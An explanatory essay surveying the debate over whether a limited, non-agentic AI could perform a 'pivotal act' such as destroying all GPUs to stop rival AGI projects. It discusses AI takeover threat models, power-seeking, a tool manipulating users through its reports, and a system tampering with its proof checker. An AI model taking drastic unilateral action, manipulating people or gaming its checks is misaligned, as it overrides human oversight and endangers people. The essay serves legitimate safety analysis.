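# Whether a non-agentic AI could carry out a pivotal act

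## What a pivotal act is and why some people want one

A pivotal act is a single action that, for a long time, prevents other actors' AI systems from causing a global catastrophe. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), introduced the term in the debate about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual work. People who think the world needs such an act usually assume that only a powerful AI that pursues goals in the world could carry it out. If a more limited system could do it, the hardest part of the problem might go away.

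Yudkowsky argues, roughly, that even if one careful group builds an AGI and keeps control of it, other developers will be close behind, and sooner or later one of them will build a system it cannot control. The first group would therefore have to use its AGI to stop everyone else. In *Ngo and Yudkowsky on alignment difficulty* (2021), the transcript of an online debate with the AI researcher Richard Ngo, Yudkowsky guessed that the group would have between three months and two years to do so, and only if a lot of other things had gone well. He could see no way for people to do it unaided. If the job did not take superhuman ability, he said, "we could go do that thing right now".

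The main difficulty is alignment, the problem of getting an AI to do what its builders intend. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of reasons for pessimism on MIRI's website, Yudkowsky says he would accept a powerful AGI that carried out some pivotal feat of engineering with a less than 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. He thinks developers are not on course to achieve even that.

### How the definition tightened

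Yudkowsky described the idea in 2015 on Arbital, a website of explanatory articles. Arbital's *Pivotal act* defines the term as any action that "will make a large positive difference a billion years later", which is broader than the definition most people now argue about. "Pivotal" originally also covered disasters, such as an AI seizing the universe. Researchers then found that they had no precise word for just the beneficial actions, so the usage changed in late 2021. Bad outcomes on that scale are now called "existential catastrophes", and "pivotal" applies only to good ones.

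He also made "pivotal act" what he calls a guarded term, one he asks people not to stretch because he expects them to want to. He worries that researchers who learn that a favourite project matters less than they had hoped will look for an argument that keeps it relevant. One of his examples is a paper on self-driving lorries and unemployment. Unemployment could slow economic growth, slower growth could make countries more hostile to one another, and that hostility could make an AI arms race harder to avoid. Even if each link holds, the paper would be only one small influence among thousands. Arbital's definition excludes it for that reason, along with curing cancer and proving the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem in mathematics.

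Yudkowsky uses a card game to show how large an effect a pivotal act must have. A dealer draws cards from a deck until an ace appears. A red ace stands for a superintelligence that turns out well, and a black ace for one that turns out badly. He writes that a card that raised the chance of a red ace from 50% to 51% would be very welcome but not pivotal, while one that changed the aces from 10% red to 90% red would be pivotal. His example of a pivotal card is an AI that copies fifty human researchers into computers and runs them at ten thousand times normal speed. The researchers would still have to solve alignment and might fail, but they would have centuries to try. He considers a world government with a strong system for monitoring dangerous technology a borderline case.

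Raemon (2022), in the LessWrong post *"Pivotal Acts" means something specific*, complained that most readers had picked the phrase up from context after MIRI released its 2021 debates, and were applying it to anything that delays AGI by a few years or decades. One commenter answered that a delay can qualify if it comes with a plan for using the time. In the commenter's example, a six-year delay is enough if a second plan is certain to work provided that humanity survives that long. Without a second plan, the delay has to last until alignment is solved. Another reader objected to the whole post and suspected that the "AI alignment researchers" whose usage Arbital describes were about half a dozen people talking in MIRI's office.

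That suspicion may well be right, and nobody has to adopt MIRI's vocabulary. But the strict definition is the useful one for asking whether a limited AI could carry out a pivotal act. Many harmless systems help a little with AI safety, so under a loose definition the answer is trivially yes.

### Two dangers, and which plans address them

A pivotal act has to deal with two rather different ways in which somebody else's AI could cause a catastrophe.

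The AI may pursue goals of its own. Yudkowsky argues in *AGI Ruin* that almost any goal gives a capable system reason to gather resources, improve itself and keep people from interfering, so it could be lethal without hating anyone. Or the AI may do exactly what its users ask, and they may ask for something like a pathogen that kills millions.

Specialists weigh the two risks differently. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), a reply to Yudkowsky, fellow alignment researcher Paul Christiano considers deliberate disempowerment by AI systems much more likely than people killing themselves off with destructive physical technologies. Google DeepMind appears to give more weight to misuse, at least in its plans. Fortune (2025) reported that the company's strategy for reducing the risks of AGI centres on preventing misuse.

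Plans that destroy or ration advanced chips work against both dangers because they would keep anyone from building the AI, whether the danger lies in its own aims or in the orders people give it. Surveillance of developers also works against both, as long as the people watching know what to look for. Either measure might miss a small model that specialises in biology, because it needs far less computing power than an AGI. Persuading governments to ban dangerous systems could also address both dangers, but only within the scope of the resulting agreement.

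Plans to speed up alignment research address only the first danger, whether the researchers are cleverer people, copies of people running on computers, or AI systems that produce proofs and designs. If the research succeeds, a developer could build an AI that does what it is told, but nothing would stop the developer from telling it to do something terrible. Success could make matters worse, because a reliable AI is a better weapon than an unreliable one. Training an AI under step-by-step supervision has the same problem, since the supervisor may be the person who means harm. Screening users and guarding a model against theft help keep a dangerous AI from bad people, but they do nothing about an AI that has bad aims itself.

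### "Burn all GPUs"

Yudkowsky's standard example of a pivotal act, from item 6 of *AGI Ruin*, is to burn all graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips on which developers train and run most large AI systems. In the debate with Ngo, he described a method in which an AI would design microscopic machines that copy themselves, spread through the open air and melt every GPU in the world while leaving everything else alone.

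He uses burning the GPUs to gauge how capable an AI would have to be to stop rival developers. An AI that could do it could certainly stop them, and he believes the weakest AI able to stop them would be only somewhat less capable, so he calls it "a mild overestimate for the rough power level" required. He also uses the example to test proposals for making AI safe, asking how each technique would help align a system capable of shutting down every GPU on Earth. He writes that many clever-sounding ideas fail this test, either because the system they describe could never do anything so large or because a system that could would no longer be easy to align.

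Yudkowsky says he does not advocate the act. His technical reason is that the machines would have to search the planet's cluttered surface for chips, with many chances to damage the wrong thing, which makes the task needlessly hard to align. He also chose an example he could disown because every pivotal act he knows of lies outside the Overton window, the range of policies that people will discuss as acceptable. He wanted to be able to tell an indignant listener that he had no plan to carry this one out.

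Yudkowsky rejects burning GPUs in his disclaimer, but he still wants somebody to do something comparably drastic. In the debate with Ngo, he said that he had a different act in mind, which he did not name, and that it was easier to align and also outside the Overton window.

Because he doesn't name the alternative, nobody else can check whether his example only mildly overestimates what the least drastic workable act would require. If the true requirement is much lower, the prospects for a limited AI are much better. Melting the GPUs may also not be enough, since ordinary processors can do much of the same work more slowly, and chip designers could try to make parts that the machines fail to recognise. Whoever melted the GPUs would therefore have to keep policing the world's computers.

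Even sympathetic readers see the political difficulty of pivotal acts. One suggested cutting the whole section on them from *Summary of "AGI Ruin"*, a shorter version on LessWrong, before any technology executive or senior officer saw it. The summary kept the section but removed the mention of GPUs.

### Objections to a single act

Many alignment researchers who share Yudkowsky's fears do not want a pivotal act. In *DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments* (2022), eight members of the team reviewed each item on his list, and the claim that a pivotal act is necessary was among those they disagreed with most. They accepted that somebody has to end the period of acute risk, but rejected the assumption that a small group would do it with one sudden, unilateral move. One of the eight thought an AGI would be better used to explain the risks of misaligned AI or help draft regulation,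 and expected most of the world to support a ban on the most ambitious systems anyway.

Christiano calls the notion misguided. He argues that aligned AI systems could gradually reduce the danger by advancing alignment research, demonstrating convincingly what unaligned systems do, and taking the opportunities for rapid growth that an unaligned AI would otherwise exploit. He also objects to the politics, because many of Yudkowsky's examples need a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for one actor to impose its will on all others. A laboratory with that much power could restrict the supply of computers, but it could also dictate a new world order, and existing states would be right to see it as a threat to their existence. Christiano admits that ordinary policy would have to succeed to a degree rare in history, but he gives this better odds than Yudkowsky gives survival.

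A commenter under Raemon's post made the related point that a nuclear power station is safe because its designers added protection in many places, so that one failure does not set off the next. The commenter conceded that armed police storming the control room at Chernobyl would have prevented the accident, but said that most safety does not come from interventions like that. Another participant replied that such rules of thumb are too general to settle a case with no precedent, and that AGI destroys the world by default unless someone takes deliberate, major action.

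Most of this disagreement is about who acts and how suddenly. In what is often called a pivotal process, many institutions would bring about a change of the same size over several years. They would still need to stop any developer who refused to go along. But the gradual route may require less of any one AI, so it matters a great deal to anyone hoping to use a limited one.

### The dilemma, and two tests for a way out

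An AI strong enough to stop every other dangerous AI may be as dangerous as the systems it is supposed to stop. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky compares it to the core of a nuclear reactor, which is safe only while its operators actively keep it from melting down. He contrasts this with a sponge, which is passively safe, meaning that it is harmless because of what it cannot do, whatever its goals. But a sponge also cannot stop a less careful company from destroying the world six months later.

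Some people hope for something in between, which Yudkowsky calls a weak pivotal act, meaning one that an AI too limited to be dangerous could carry out. He flatly denies that any exists, while the eight DeepMind researchers were divided. Yudkowsky would like to be wrong. He told Ngo that if an AI that only proved mathematical theorems could save the world, building it would immediately become the obvious line of research. The central question for limited AI, according to Arbital, is whether there is a pivotal act such that an AI able to do that one thing, and not certain others, is much safer to build.

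Any proposed answer has to pass two tests. One is whether the restriction itself makes the system safe. It should rule out a catastrophe even if the system turns out to have bad goals or the person giving it instructions has bad intentions. If safety depends on the system having the right goals, the developer still has to solve the alignment problem.

The other test is whether the result would hold against developers who do not cooperate. Some company or government will hear the arguments for restraint and build an unrestricted AI anyway, so a plan fails if it assumes that every developer will choose the safer design. A plan can pass by making unrestricted AI physically impossible to build, by effectively enforcing a ban, or by giving everyone else a defence that works.

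A sponge is safe because it can do so little, but it would not stop anyone from building dangerous AI. An AI that could burn every GPU would probably stop everyone, at least for a while, but its limits would not make it safe. Arbital also describes a theorem prover so tightly confined that it can only confirm whether theorems chosen in advance are provable. It might well be harmless, but Yudkowsky could find no obvious way to save the world with its answers.

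## What makes an AI system non-agentic

People call chess programs, protein models and chatbots non-agentic, but they mean something different each time. A chess program can only play chess. A protein model makes a prediction and stops. A chatbot can discuss almost anything, but its answers have little effect until somebody acts on them. Any of these limits might make a system harmless but might also keep it from carrying out a pivotal act, so it matters which limit a system has.

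### Four properties under one word

A narrow AI is competent in only one domain, however good it is in that domain. A system with no goals about the world does not choose its outputs for their effects outside the computer. A system that does not plan beyond its next output never chooses that output to prepare for a later one. A system with no power to act can produce text, designs or numbers, but these have no effect outside the computer until a person decides to use them.

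It is hard to tell whether a system has goals, because anyone can describe any behaviour as the pursuit of some goal. A better test is whether the system's output depends on the output's expected effects. A weather model produces the same forecast whether or not it will cause a panic, while a system that aimed to keep the public calm would change a forecast that was likely to cause one.

A system can lack any one part of agency and have all the others. A self-driving car is narrow, but it aims to get a passenger somewhere, plans a route and steers itself. A general-purpose model that spends a week writing and running programs to find a mathematical proof has breadth, plans ahead and acts on a computer, but its goal is only to produce a string of symbols that a proof checker will accept. A similar model could control the heating, lights and locks of a large building and make, every second,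 whichever adjustment most improves the occupants' comfort at that moment. It would have a goal about the world and the power to pursue it, but it wouldn't plan. An AI strategist on a disconnected computer might aim to win an election for one candidate and work out a two-year campaign, but it could only print the plan.

The mathematician is the weakest of these examples because a proof checker is also a physical machine, and a capable enough system might find it easier to tamper with the checker than to find the proof. Chess engines avoid this problem because their designers specify every legal move, and all of those moves are within the game. Nobody can write such a list for a general system, so it is hard to be sure that its goals will stay limited to the formal problem.

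### Five hard cases

| System | Broad competence | Goals about the world | Planning | Power to act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess engine | No | No, only about the board | Yes, many moves ahead | Only if someone connects it to live games |
| AlphaFold | No | No | No | No |
| Language model answering one question | Yes | Unclear | Within the answer | No |
| The same model in a loop with tools | Yes | Yes, from the user's request | Yes | Yes |
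| Planner whose plans people carry out | Usually | Yes, if it ranks plans by their results | Yes | Only through people |

AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting a protein's shape from its chemical sequence, lacks all four parts of agency. It is about as passive as Yudkowsky's sponge, but it does scientific work that nobody could do by hand. The chess engine plans further ahead than any person and is still harmless, which suggests that the danger depends on what the plans are about, not on planning alone.

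Language models are harder to classify. Developers first train them to predict text, then adjust them using feedback on their answers. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), an essay against building AGI, the physicist Anthony Aguirre writes that the user supplies the goal when a model works on a particular task, but that AI systems can also form goals nobody gave them. Newer models reason at length before they reply, so they do some planning even when they answer a single question.

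In the last case, only people act, but the planner may have every other part of agency. If it ranks plans by how well they achieve some result, it acts through the people who carry them out. *Tools versus agents*, a LessWrong post, gives a hypothetical example in which someone asks such a system to prevent human suffering and gets back a list that includes both killing everyone and curing all diseases.

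### Karnofsky's tool and Yudkowsky's reply

The best-known argument about AI without the power to act began with a charity evaluation by Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of GiveWell, which recommends charities to donors. People kept asking him about the Singularity Institute (now MIRI), which wanted to work out how to build an AGI whose goals were compatible with human ones. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky (2012) put the chance of disaster above 90%, even if a hundred of the world's most intelligent and experienced people had checked the argument that the AGI was safe. His concern was that nobody could test the theory before the world's safety depended on it. He thought the institute had neglected the safer option of building an AGI without goals.

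Holden Karnofsky's example of a non-agentic AI was Google Maps. It scores several routes on things like distance and traffic, then displays the best one. If the driver dislikes the route, she can change the settings or ignore the suggestion, and the program has no goal that tricking her would serve.

Karnofsky reduced the difference between a tool and an agent to one line of the program. Both begin by calculating which action would maximise some quantity, given a fixed set of data. The agent then executes that action, while the tool summarises the calculation for the user, including what the action would probably cause and which alternatives also scored well. Programmers can leave out the execution if it is separable from the calculation, as he believed it is in nearly all modern software. He saw the kind of "oracle" the institute had discussed as an agent locked in a box and made to answer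 questions, whereas his tool would have no reason to escape.

He expected several objections. One was that a tool must gather data to score its options, and gathering data is a kind of action. He answered that the tool could work from the data it had and, if it needed more, explain what to collect and why. Another was that people would build agents anyway to get ahead of their rivals. He replied that anyone so reckless would be unlikely to slow down for a theory of safe goals either, so security measures would be needed to stop them from launching unsafe agents. That may be right, but the tool would still fall well short of a pivotal act, because somebody would have to provide the security.

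Yudkowsky had argued that even an AI that only answers questions needs goals, because it has to decide what to learn and how to pick one answer out of all the possible ones. Karnofsky found this vague and objected that it did not explain why powerful optimisation could not run in tool mode, as it does in ordinary software. *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*, a repost with readers' comments, reproduces the passage in full.

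In a longer reply later in 2012, Yudkowsky pointed out that Karnofsky's sketch needed four components that nobody knew how to build: one to infer what the user wants, one to predict the consequences of actions, one to find good plans, and one to explain them.

The component that finds plans cannot check every possible action, so it has to search cleverly. Yudkowsky used the Rubik's cube as an example. Researchers took about fifteen years to prove that some positions need at least 20 moves, and another fifteen to write a program that solves every position in 20 or fewer. A tool that could improve on that kind of human work would have to do original research and write its own programs. It would keep this planning ability even if it could no longer act.

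Yudkowsky was more worried about the component that explains plans. Suppose the tool recommends a DNA sequence and reports that the resulting protein cures cancer. People may be unable to check whether the protein even folds as predicted. A designer might require the tool to make its reports understandable, but then the tool has to choose its words for their effect on a human mind. In an example Yudkowsky borrowed from a reader, a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease, and the tool accurately reports that the disease is incurable and he will soon die. The patient then kills himself, which meets the literal request because the disease is gone and the treatment cost nothing.

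Karnofsky's proposal removes the AI's power to act. Yudkowsky shows that a goal about one small part of the world, the user's mind, could return through the AI's report, but not that it must. A program that fills in a fixed template, as Google Maps more or less does, does not choose its words for their effect on the user. But its users may then get a plan they cannot evaluate, and would have to trust it where it goes beyond what people can work out for themselves.

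### Drexler's bounded services

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) addresses the worry about manipulation by changing what the system maximises. A system that advises a client could choose the message with the best expected outcome given that the client reads it. Frightening or flattering the client may then score well, because it changes what the client does. Alternatively, the system could rate each plan by its expected outcome given that the client carries it out, and report the ratings. The client's likelihood of accepting a plan doesn't affect its rating, so the system gains nothing from persuasion. Drexler concedes that competition may still favour systems whose messages are perversely appealing.

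K. Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his early work on nanotechnology, thinks the debate about AGI borrowed its picture of intelligence from people, who have single minds with lasting goals. He notes that companies mostly sell AI as services, such as translation or image recognition. In a proposal he calls comprehensive AI services, he expects these to multiply until together they can do anything an AGI could, including developing new services. Some would be agents, but each would be built for a particular task, and nobody would need a single agent in charge of everything.

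His main example is translation. A translator would do better work if it knew a great deal of psychology, history, chemistry and engineering, perhaps more than any person does. But its task is only to turn one text into another, and it is done when the translation is finished. Gaining computers or influence next week would not improve today's translation. If the developers also train the system to be efficient, they penalize any thinking that does not help it translate. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* of the report imagines a superintelligent Google Translate that handles multilingual puns with ease but is still only a translation app.

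An AI translator shows that a system can have broad knowledge without broad competence. It also suggests why some capable systems would not seek power. Drexler links the drive for resources and self-preservation to goals that have indefinite scope and concern the indefinite future, and a translator has no such goal.

A pivotal act fits much less well, because stopping every rival developer would take months or years and many different skills, so somebody would have to coordinate the services. If an AI coordinates them, it closely resembles the planner in the last row of the table. *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything* (Drexler, 2025) proposes dividing the work as large organisations do. Some AI systems draft alternative plans, people choose among them, other systems carry out tasks with limited authority and resources, and others check the results. Drexler says that this reduces the risks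 without eliminating them. His earlier report also warns that the services could help people build dangerous agents and could empower people who mean harm, and it says that the conditions for avoiding agent-like behaviour need further study.

Drexler also predicted that AGI agents would offer "no compelling value" over a suite of services. That prediction has held up less well than his point about translators. The leading products are general models that translate, write programs and give advice, and Aguirre describes companies putting vast resources into making them autonomous.

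### Autonomy, generality and intelligence

Aguirre agrees with Drexler that people can have most of the benefits of AI without AGI, but he attributes the danger to a combination of three properties. He reads the letters of AGI as autonomy (independence of action), generality (breadth of scope and the ability to adapt) and intelligence (competence at cognitive tasks). Full AGI has all three at or above the level of the most capable people. He argues that only humans have this combination now, and that it is what would allow AI to replace people wholesale.

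Aguirre's definition lets a designer choose whether to limit a system's autonomy, generality, or intelligence. AlphaFold is highly competent at its task but has little autonomy or generality. A chatbot can be general and fairly intelligent as long as a person directs it. An autonomous system may be acceptable if its job is small enough. Aguirre's use of "tool AI" is therefore looser than Karnofsky's, since it includes competent agents as long as they are narrow and controllable. He bases his policy proposals on not combining all three properties in one system.

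His "autonomy" combines the last three columns of the table (goals, planning and the power to act). That is reasonable for a regulator who wants a rough measure of danger, but it hides the distinction between planning and acting, which Karnofsky's proposal depends on. Whether a planner that cannot act has a lot of autonomy or only a little depends on whether autonomy means deciding what to do or carrying out actions.

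The definition is also more useful for assessing the risk of losing control of an AI than the risk of misuse. A narrow system that designs pathogens for whoever asks has little generality and no autonomy. Aguirre thinks governments can manage the risks of tools, as they do with other powerful technologies. Even if he is right, low autonomy does not make such a system passively safe, because someone still has to manage the risks.

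### Whether training brings agency back

Gwern Branwen, an independent writer on AI and statistics, believes that tool AIs are unstable. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, he argues that agents will outcompete them because agents are more intelligent and worth more to their owners.

Branwen's economic argument is that requiring human approval limits how much a faster AI can help. If approval takes up half the time of each decision, even an infinitely fast AI can only double the overall speed. People may also stop adding anything useful. In "advanced chess", where each side is a person with a chess program, the human players at first chose most of the moves. By about 2007, Branwen writes, wins increasingly came from the other human's mistakes, including clicks on the wrong square. Yudkowsky had made a similar point against Karnofsky's claim that software naturally takes the form of a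 tool. He noted that cars adjust their fuel mixture and trading programs place orders without human approval, and that people simply notice the software that does require it.

Branwen's more original argument, about intelligence, is that a system learns better when it can choose what to learn from. Suppose a program has to find the point on a line where the labels change from "no" to "yes". If it receives labelled points at random, it needs on the order of 100 to reduce its error to 1%. If it can choose which point to have labelled next, it can halve the remaining interval each time and needs about seven. He finds the same advantage at every level of machine learning, from which part of an image a network examines to how engineers design the network itself.

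AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, is Branwen's clearest example of training for results. It first learned to predict the moves of human players, which made it about as good as a professional. It then played against itself, with victory as the reward, and became superhuman, partly because it could explore positions that never came up in human games. Branwen also gives a short proof that an agent can never be worse than a tool, provided that it has enough data to learn when acting doesn't help. The agent can always choose to do nothing except answer questions, as a tool does.

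All of this is good evidence that choosing and exploring improve performance, but much weaker evidence that systems develop goals about the world in the process. A network that decides where to look in a photograph is acting only in a very limited sense, and after all its self-play, AlphaGo's only goals still concerned the board. The proof shows that the best agent is at least as capable as the best tool, but a tool that is less capable than an agent may still be capable enough to carry out a pivotal act.

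Drexler's account of training is more convincing here. Developers select a model for how well it performs tasks, and its survival is not part of the score. He thinks the usual result is "responsive agency", in which a system applies its intelligence when given a task and otherwise does nothing. He says that even a system that learned by winning games has not learned to want to play them.

But he names several ways a more troublesome kind of agency can still arise, including reinforcement learning (training by reward) through extended interaction with an environment, designs that keep a goal in place over time, and economic pressure. Language models add another, because they learn patterns of behavior from text full of people who want to survive and gain power. Branwen thought this sort of danger was mostly theoretical until he saw how well GPT-3, an early language model trained only to predict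 text, could imitate agents.

Training an AI for results therefore seems to reintroduce whatever agency the results require. Rewarding it for winning at Go produces planning about Go, while rewarding it for making a company profitable over a year would favour a system that acquires resources, deals with rivals and avoids interruption. This is a problem for anyone who hopes to train a limited AI directly on something as large as a pivotal act.

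### What users can add

The other, much shorter route back to agency is to run a language model in a loop. A model in a chat window cannot act, but anyone with access to it can write a small program that sends it a task and prompts it for a command. The program runs the command, adds the result to the conversation and prompts for the next one until the model signals that it has finished. With a web browser and the ability to run code, the model can do most of what an office worker can do at a desk, without any change to its parameters.

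Readers anticipated this when they first discussed Karnofsky's proposal. One of them parodied a tool that displays its plan for world peace above the words "press Enter", and two years later there is peace because only the crickets are left. Others observed that the technology for a general tool is also enough to build a general agent, and that people already wanted agents enough to buy robots to clean their living rooms.

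A person has to add agency in these cases, so it is slightly misleading to say that it comes back "by itself". But the difference may not matter much for safety, because a system that lacks only the power to act stays a tool only as long as everyone who can run it chooses to keep it one.

Limiting what a model can do is a more reliable way to keep it non-agentic than limiting how it is used, because a careless user can ignore limits on use. Somebody could run AlphaFold in a loop for years and would get only protein structures. To build an agent around it, they would have to add another system that decides which proteins to study and what to do with the results, and the agency would come from that system.

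Developers have been adding the parts that non-agentic systems lack. Aguirre wrote in March 2025 that general AI had so far remained tool-like, partly by design but mostly because the models were not competent enough to be trusted with complex actions. By then, companies had informally named 2025 the "year of the agent", and OpenAI had released Deep Research, which does multi-step research on the internet.

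He pointed out that a task of 20 steps, each of which has to go right, needs 97% reliability at every step to succeed even half the time. By the same reasoning, a task of 200 steps needs about 99.7%, unless the system can notice and repair its own mistakes. He did not expect this difficulty to hold agents back for long. For both planning and the ability to act on goals, he gave only a 5% chance that developers would need new techniques to reach human level.

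## The argument that no safe, weak system could do it

Yudkowsky accepts that a limited AI can be harmless, but he denies that a harmless AI could stop the next developer from building a lethal one. He gives his reasons in five of the numbered items in *AGI Ruin*. Each item adds a premise, though the items overlap and he doesn't arrange them as a proof.

### The five premises

In item 5, Yudkowsky argues that a weak system would do nothing to stop rivals, a problem he used to call the "safe-but-useless" trade-off. People keep suggesting that developers use AI only for some task that sounds safe. He thinks these suggestions nearly always fail, either because the task needs powerful thinking that isn't passively safe or, more often, because the task is safe but doesn't stop a rival from destroying the world six months later.

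In item 7, Yudkowsky generalizes that complaint, saying he thinks no weak pivotal act exists. Such an act would have to use an AI weak enough to be passively safe, prevent any other AGI from destroying the world a year later, and be something people can't already do without the AI. People can't stop the other developers today, because those developers don't want to be stopped and are roughly as capable as anyone trying to stop them. Anyone who turns to an AI for help is asking for something they could not work out themselves, and he believes that any AI able to supply it would be too powerful to be safe through weakness. His example of a harmless project that falls short is having the language model GPT-4 argue about everything on Twitter in a scientifically literate way.

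In the phrase "weak pivotal act", "weak" describes the AI, not the act. A commenter explained this in *Is this a weak pivotal act*, a LessWrong discussion of nanobots that would eat only dangerous AGIs. Another participant, who had taken "weak" to mean politically mild, then agreed that finding a weak pivotal act was very hard and probably impossible.

According to item 8, training tends to find the method that solves a problem most easily, and that method usually solves other problems too. For example, nobody can build a system that is able to drive red cars but not blue ones.

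According to item 9, the builders of a useful system would therefore have to run it at a level of capability where it could kill everyone or make itself more dangerous, and trust its design to prevent that.

In item 11, Yudkowsky argues that an AI could not learn to carry out a pivotal act by repeatedly trying and failing. A program can play millions of games of Go because losing does no harm. An AI could not make a thousand failed attempts at burning all GPUs, if only because people would notice, and a million failed attempts at nanotechnology would be too expensive. It would have to learn on cheap, safe tasks and then apply that ability to a very different one. Yudkowsky knows of no safe ability that would transfer well enough to stop the next AGI project two years later, and he says people have looked for one.

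### The same argument with three sets

The logic is easier to check in terms of three sets of tasks. This is a reconstruction, and Yudkowsky doesn't use the notation himself.

- **P** contains the tasks that would stop all other projects from causing a catastrophe.
- **W** contains the tasks that a system too weak to be dangerous could do.
- **H** contains the tasks that people can do now.

The argument has two premises. The first is that every task in both W and P is also in H (W ∩ P ⊆ H). The second is that no task in P is in H (P ∩ H = ∅). A weak pivotal act would be in both W and P, so by the first premise people could do it now. But by the second premise people can't do any pivotal task now. This is a contradiction, so W and P have no task in common.

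The reasoning is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a premise. A counterexample to the first premise has to be a harmless machine that outperforms people at a pivotal task. AlphaFold shows that safe systems can do things people can't, but it isn't a counterexample, because predicting the shape of a protein doesn't stop anybody from building an AGI.

The main problem with the argument is that "can do now" is ambiguous. If H contains everything that people are able to do, given enough time and agreement, the first premise is fairly plausible but the second is doubtful, since governments could in principle close every factory that makes advanced chips. If H contains only what people will actually get done before it is too late, the second premise is hard to dispute, because nobody has carried out a pivotal act, but the first is doubtful, because a weak system might supply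 the missing labour or remove an obstacle to agreement. The argument fails if it uses the broad reading of H for one premise and the narrow reading for the other.

Yudkowsky probably means something in between, namely what a worried group could achieve in the time available and against opposition. That reading avoids the equivocation and makes both premises empirical claims, which need evidence.

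### Bensinger's structured version

The philosopher David Chalmers asked whether anyone had set out the argument for expecting disaster from AGI with explicit premises and a conclusion. Rob Bensinger, then at MIRI, answered with *An artificially structured argument for expecting AGI ruin* (2023), which he presented as his own attempt, not MIRI's official view.

Bensinger writes about "STEM-level AGI", meaning AI with the basic mental machinery to reason about all the hard sciences roughly as well as people do. He argues that, by default, such systems will want to kill everyone if they can, unless they value human survival for its own sake, and that they won't value it. He also argues that developers will soon make them capable enough to succeed. He thinks the breakthroughs in alignment or global coordination that could prevent this are very unlikely to come in time, so he concludes that ruin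 is very likely.

Two of Bensinger's subsidiary premises are meant to rule out a pivotal act as a way out. They are that an AGI capable of such an act will be very hard to keep from seeking power, and that developers won't know how to make an early AGI want to perform one safely. A weak pivotal act would avoid both problems, because the AI would be too weak for its goals to matter. Bensinger relies on items 7 and 9 of Yudkowsky's list to argue against this possibility, but he is more cautious than Yudkowsky. He writes that it seems "very likely" that no such acts exist, since nobody has produced an example.

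He also gives a reason that Yudkowsky's five items mostly leave implicit. The promising pivotal acts seem to need new science, which requires a mind to direct most of its effort at the few questions that matter among an enormous number that don't. It will be hard to keep a system that is strategic about its own thoughts from being strategic about the outside world. He argues that adding people to the process doesn't necessarily help, because someone who carries messages between parts of a system may not understand what the messages will cause.

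This argument is good for nanotechnology but weaker as a claim about every possible pivotal act. The broader claim depends on which acts are considered, and Bensinger concedes that MIRI has not published a detailed account of them.

In a footnote, Bensinger estimates that the easiest pivotal acts are "somewhat harder" than the easiest ways for a misaligned AGI to seize power, and he expects AGI to become capable of both at around the same time. If we treat power as a single quantity, a weak pivotal act exists only if an AI can carry one out at a lower level of power than the level at which it becomes dangerous. Bensinger puts the level needed for a pivotal act a little higher. If he has slightly overestimated how hard it is to stop other developers, or slightly underestimated how hard it is to take over the world, the order reverses. Nobody has measured either level, so such a small gap can't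 justify flatly denying that a weak pivotal act exists.

### Possible but too slow

Bensinger believes that people could do at least one of the things for which MIRI wants an AGI. A reader asked him why human scientists, if they count as generally intelligent, can't already carry out pivotal acts. He replied that many of the acts he has in mind need advanced nanotechnology, and that people could build it without AGI, but he expects misaligned AGI to kill everyone first. In an unpublished 2017 draft, he and a MIRI researcher had estimated the difficulty in years of work by ten copies of the mathematician John von Neumann.

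If time is the obstacle, many copies of a modest system might remove it. Suppose a project would take 500 engineers 20 years, or 10,000 years of work in all. A hundred thousand copies of an AI only as good as one of those engineers could finish in about five weeks if the work divided perfectly, but it won't. If the project includes four years of experiments that each depend on the last, it will take at least four years however many copies work on it. Another reader made this point against Bensinger's own scenario of a sudden takeover, arguing that extra thinking can't replace experiments or the slow work of fixing what goes wrong. That limit applies to a dangerous AGI as well as to many weak systems, so it doesn't obviously favour either side.

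A different worry is that running many copies of a weak system may not make up for its lack of ability. Bensinger quotes his colleague Nate Soares, who expects he could do a lot with 100,000 hours of work by trained software engineers that he couldn't do with a million hours from six-year-olds. Soares is surely right, but his comparison only counts against copies of a system that works like a six-year-old. Christiano describes an intermediate case in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, his reply to Yudkowsky. He argues that AI systems have such large advantages in speed and cost that they could transform the world well before they understand most of it better than people do.

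The more serious problem is that the copies may not be weak as a group. A hundred thousand tireless engineers working to one plan could do a great deal of harm, even if each could do very little alone. Bensinger points out that a group of interacting systems can have goals that no single member has. Whether the group stays passively safe depends on how the copies are coordinated. Separate copies that each solve a small problem for a human team are still weak in the relevant sense, but a group that an AI manager directs towards a distant result probably isn't.

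### Possible but unwanted

Some pivotal tasks may be within people's power and lack only support. One reader of Yudkowsky's list wondered whether the necessary acts might be quite dull, such as talking to the people who run the leading laboratories. Others replied that the benefits of AI are large, that cheating would be hard to detect, and that a new company could always continue where an old one had stopped.

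The eight researchers in *DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments* divided largely along this line. One of those who rejected item 5 suggested using narrow AI to help people cooperate. Another rejected item 9 because people, alone or with narrow AI, could end the period of danger without any system ever having dangerous capabilities. Several of those who agreed with item 7 attached conditions. One agreed only if a pivotal act has to be a single dramatic move, and another only if it has to prevent every other AGI from coming into existence.

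Yudkowsky's best answer is that developers who don't want to be stopped can use the same weak systems to argue, lobby and evade inspection. A harmless AI that anybody can run gives no lasting advantage to people who want restraint, unless restraint is easier to argue for or enforce than its opposite, which it may be. In that case, though, the outcome depends more on politics than on the AI, and item 7 contains very little argument about politics. Christiano criticizes this in particular. He thinks that preferring overwhelming force to ordinary policy influence requires extreme confidence about how governments behave, and that Yudkowsky doesn't know enough about government to have that confidence.

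### Safe through weakness or through narrowness

In item 7, Yudkowsky denies that any AI able to carry out a pivotal act could be safe "in virtue of its weakness", as a sponge is. This leaves open whether a very powerful AI could be safe because it is narrow. A chess engine, for example, can beat every living player and is safe because it is strong only at chess.

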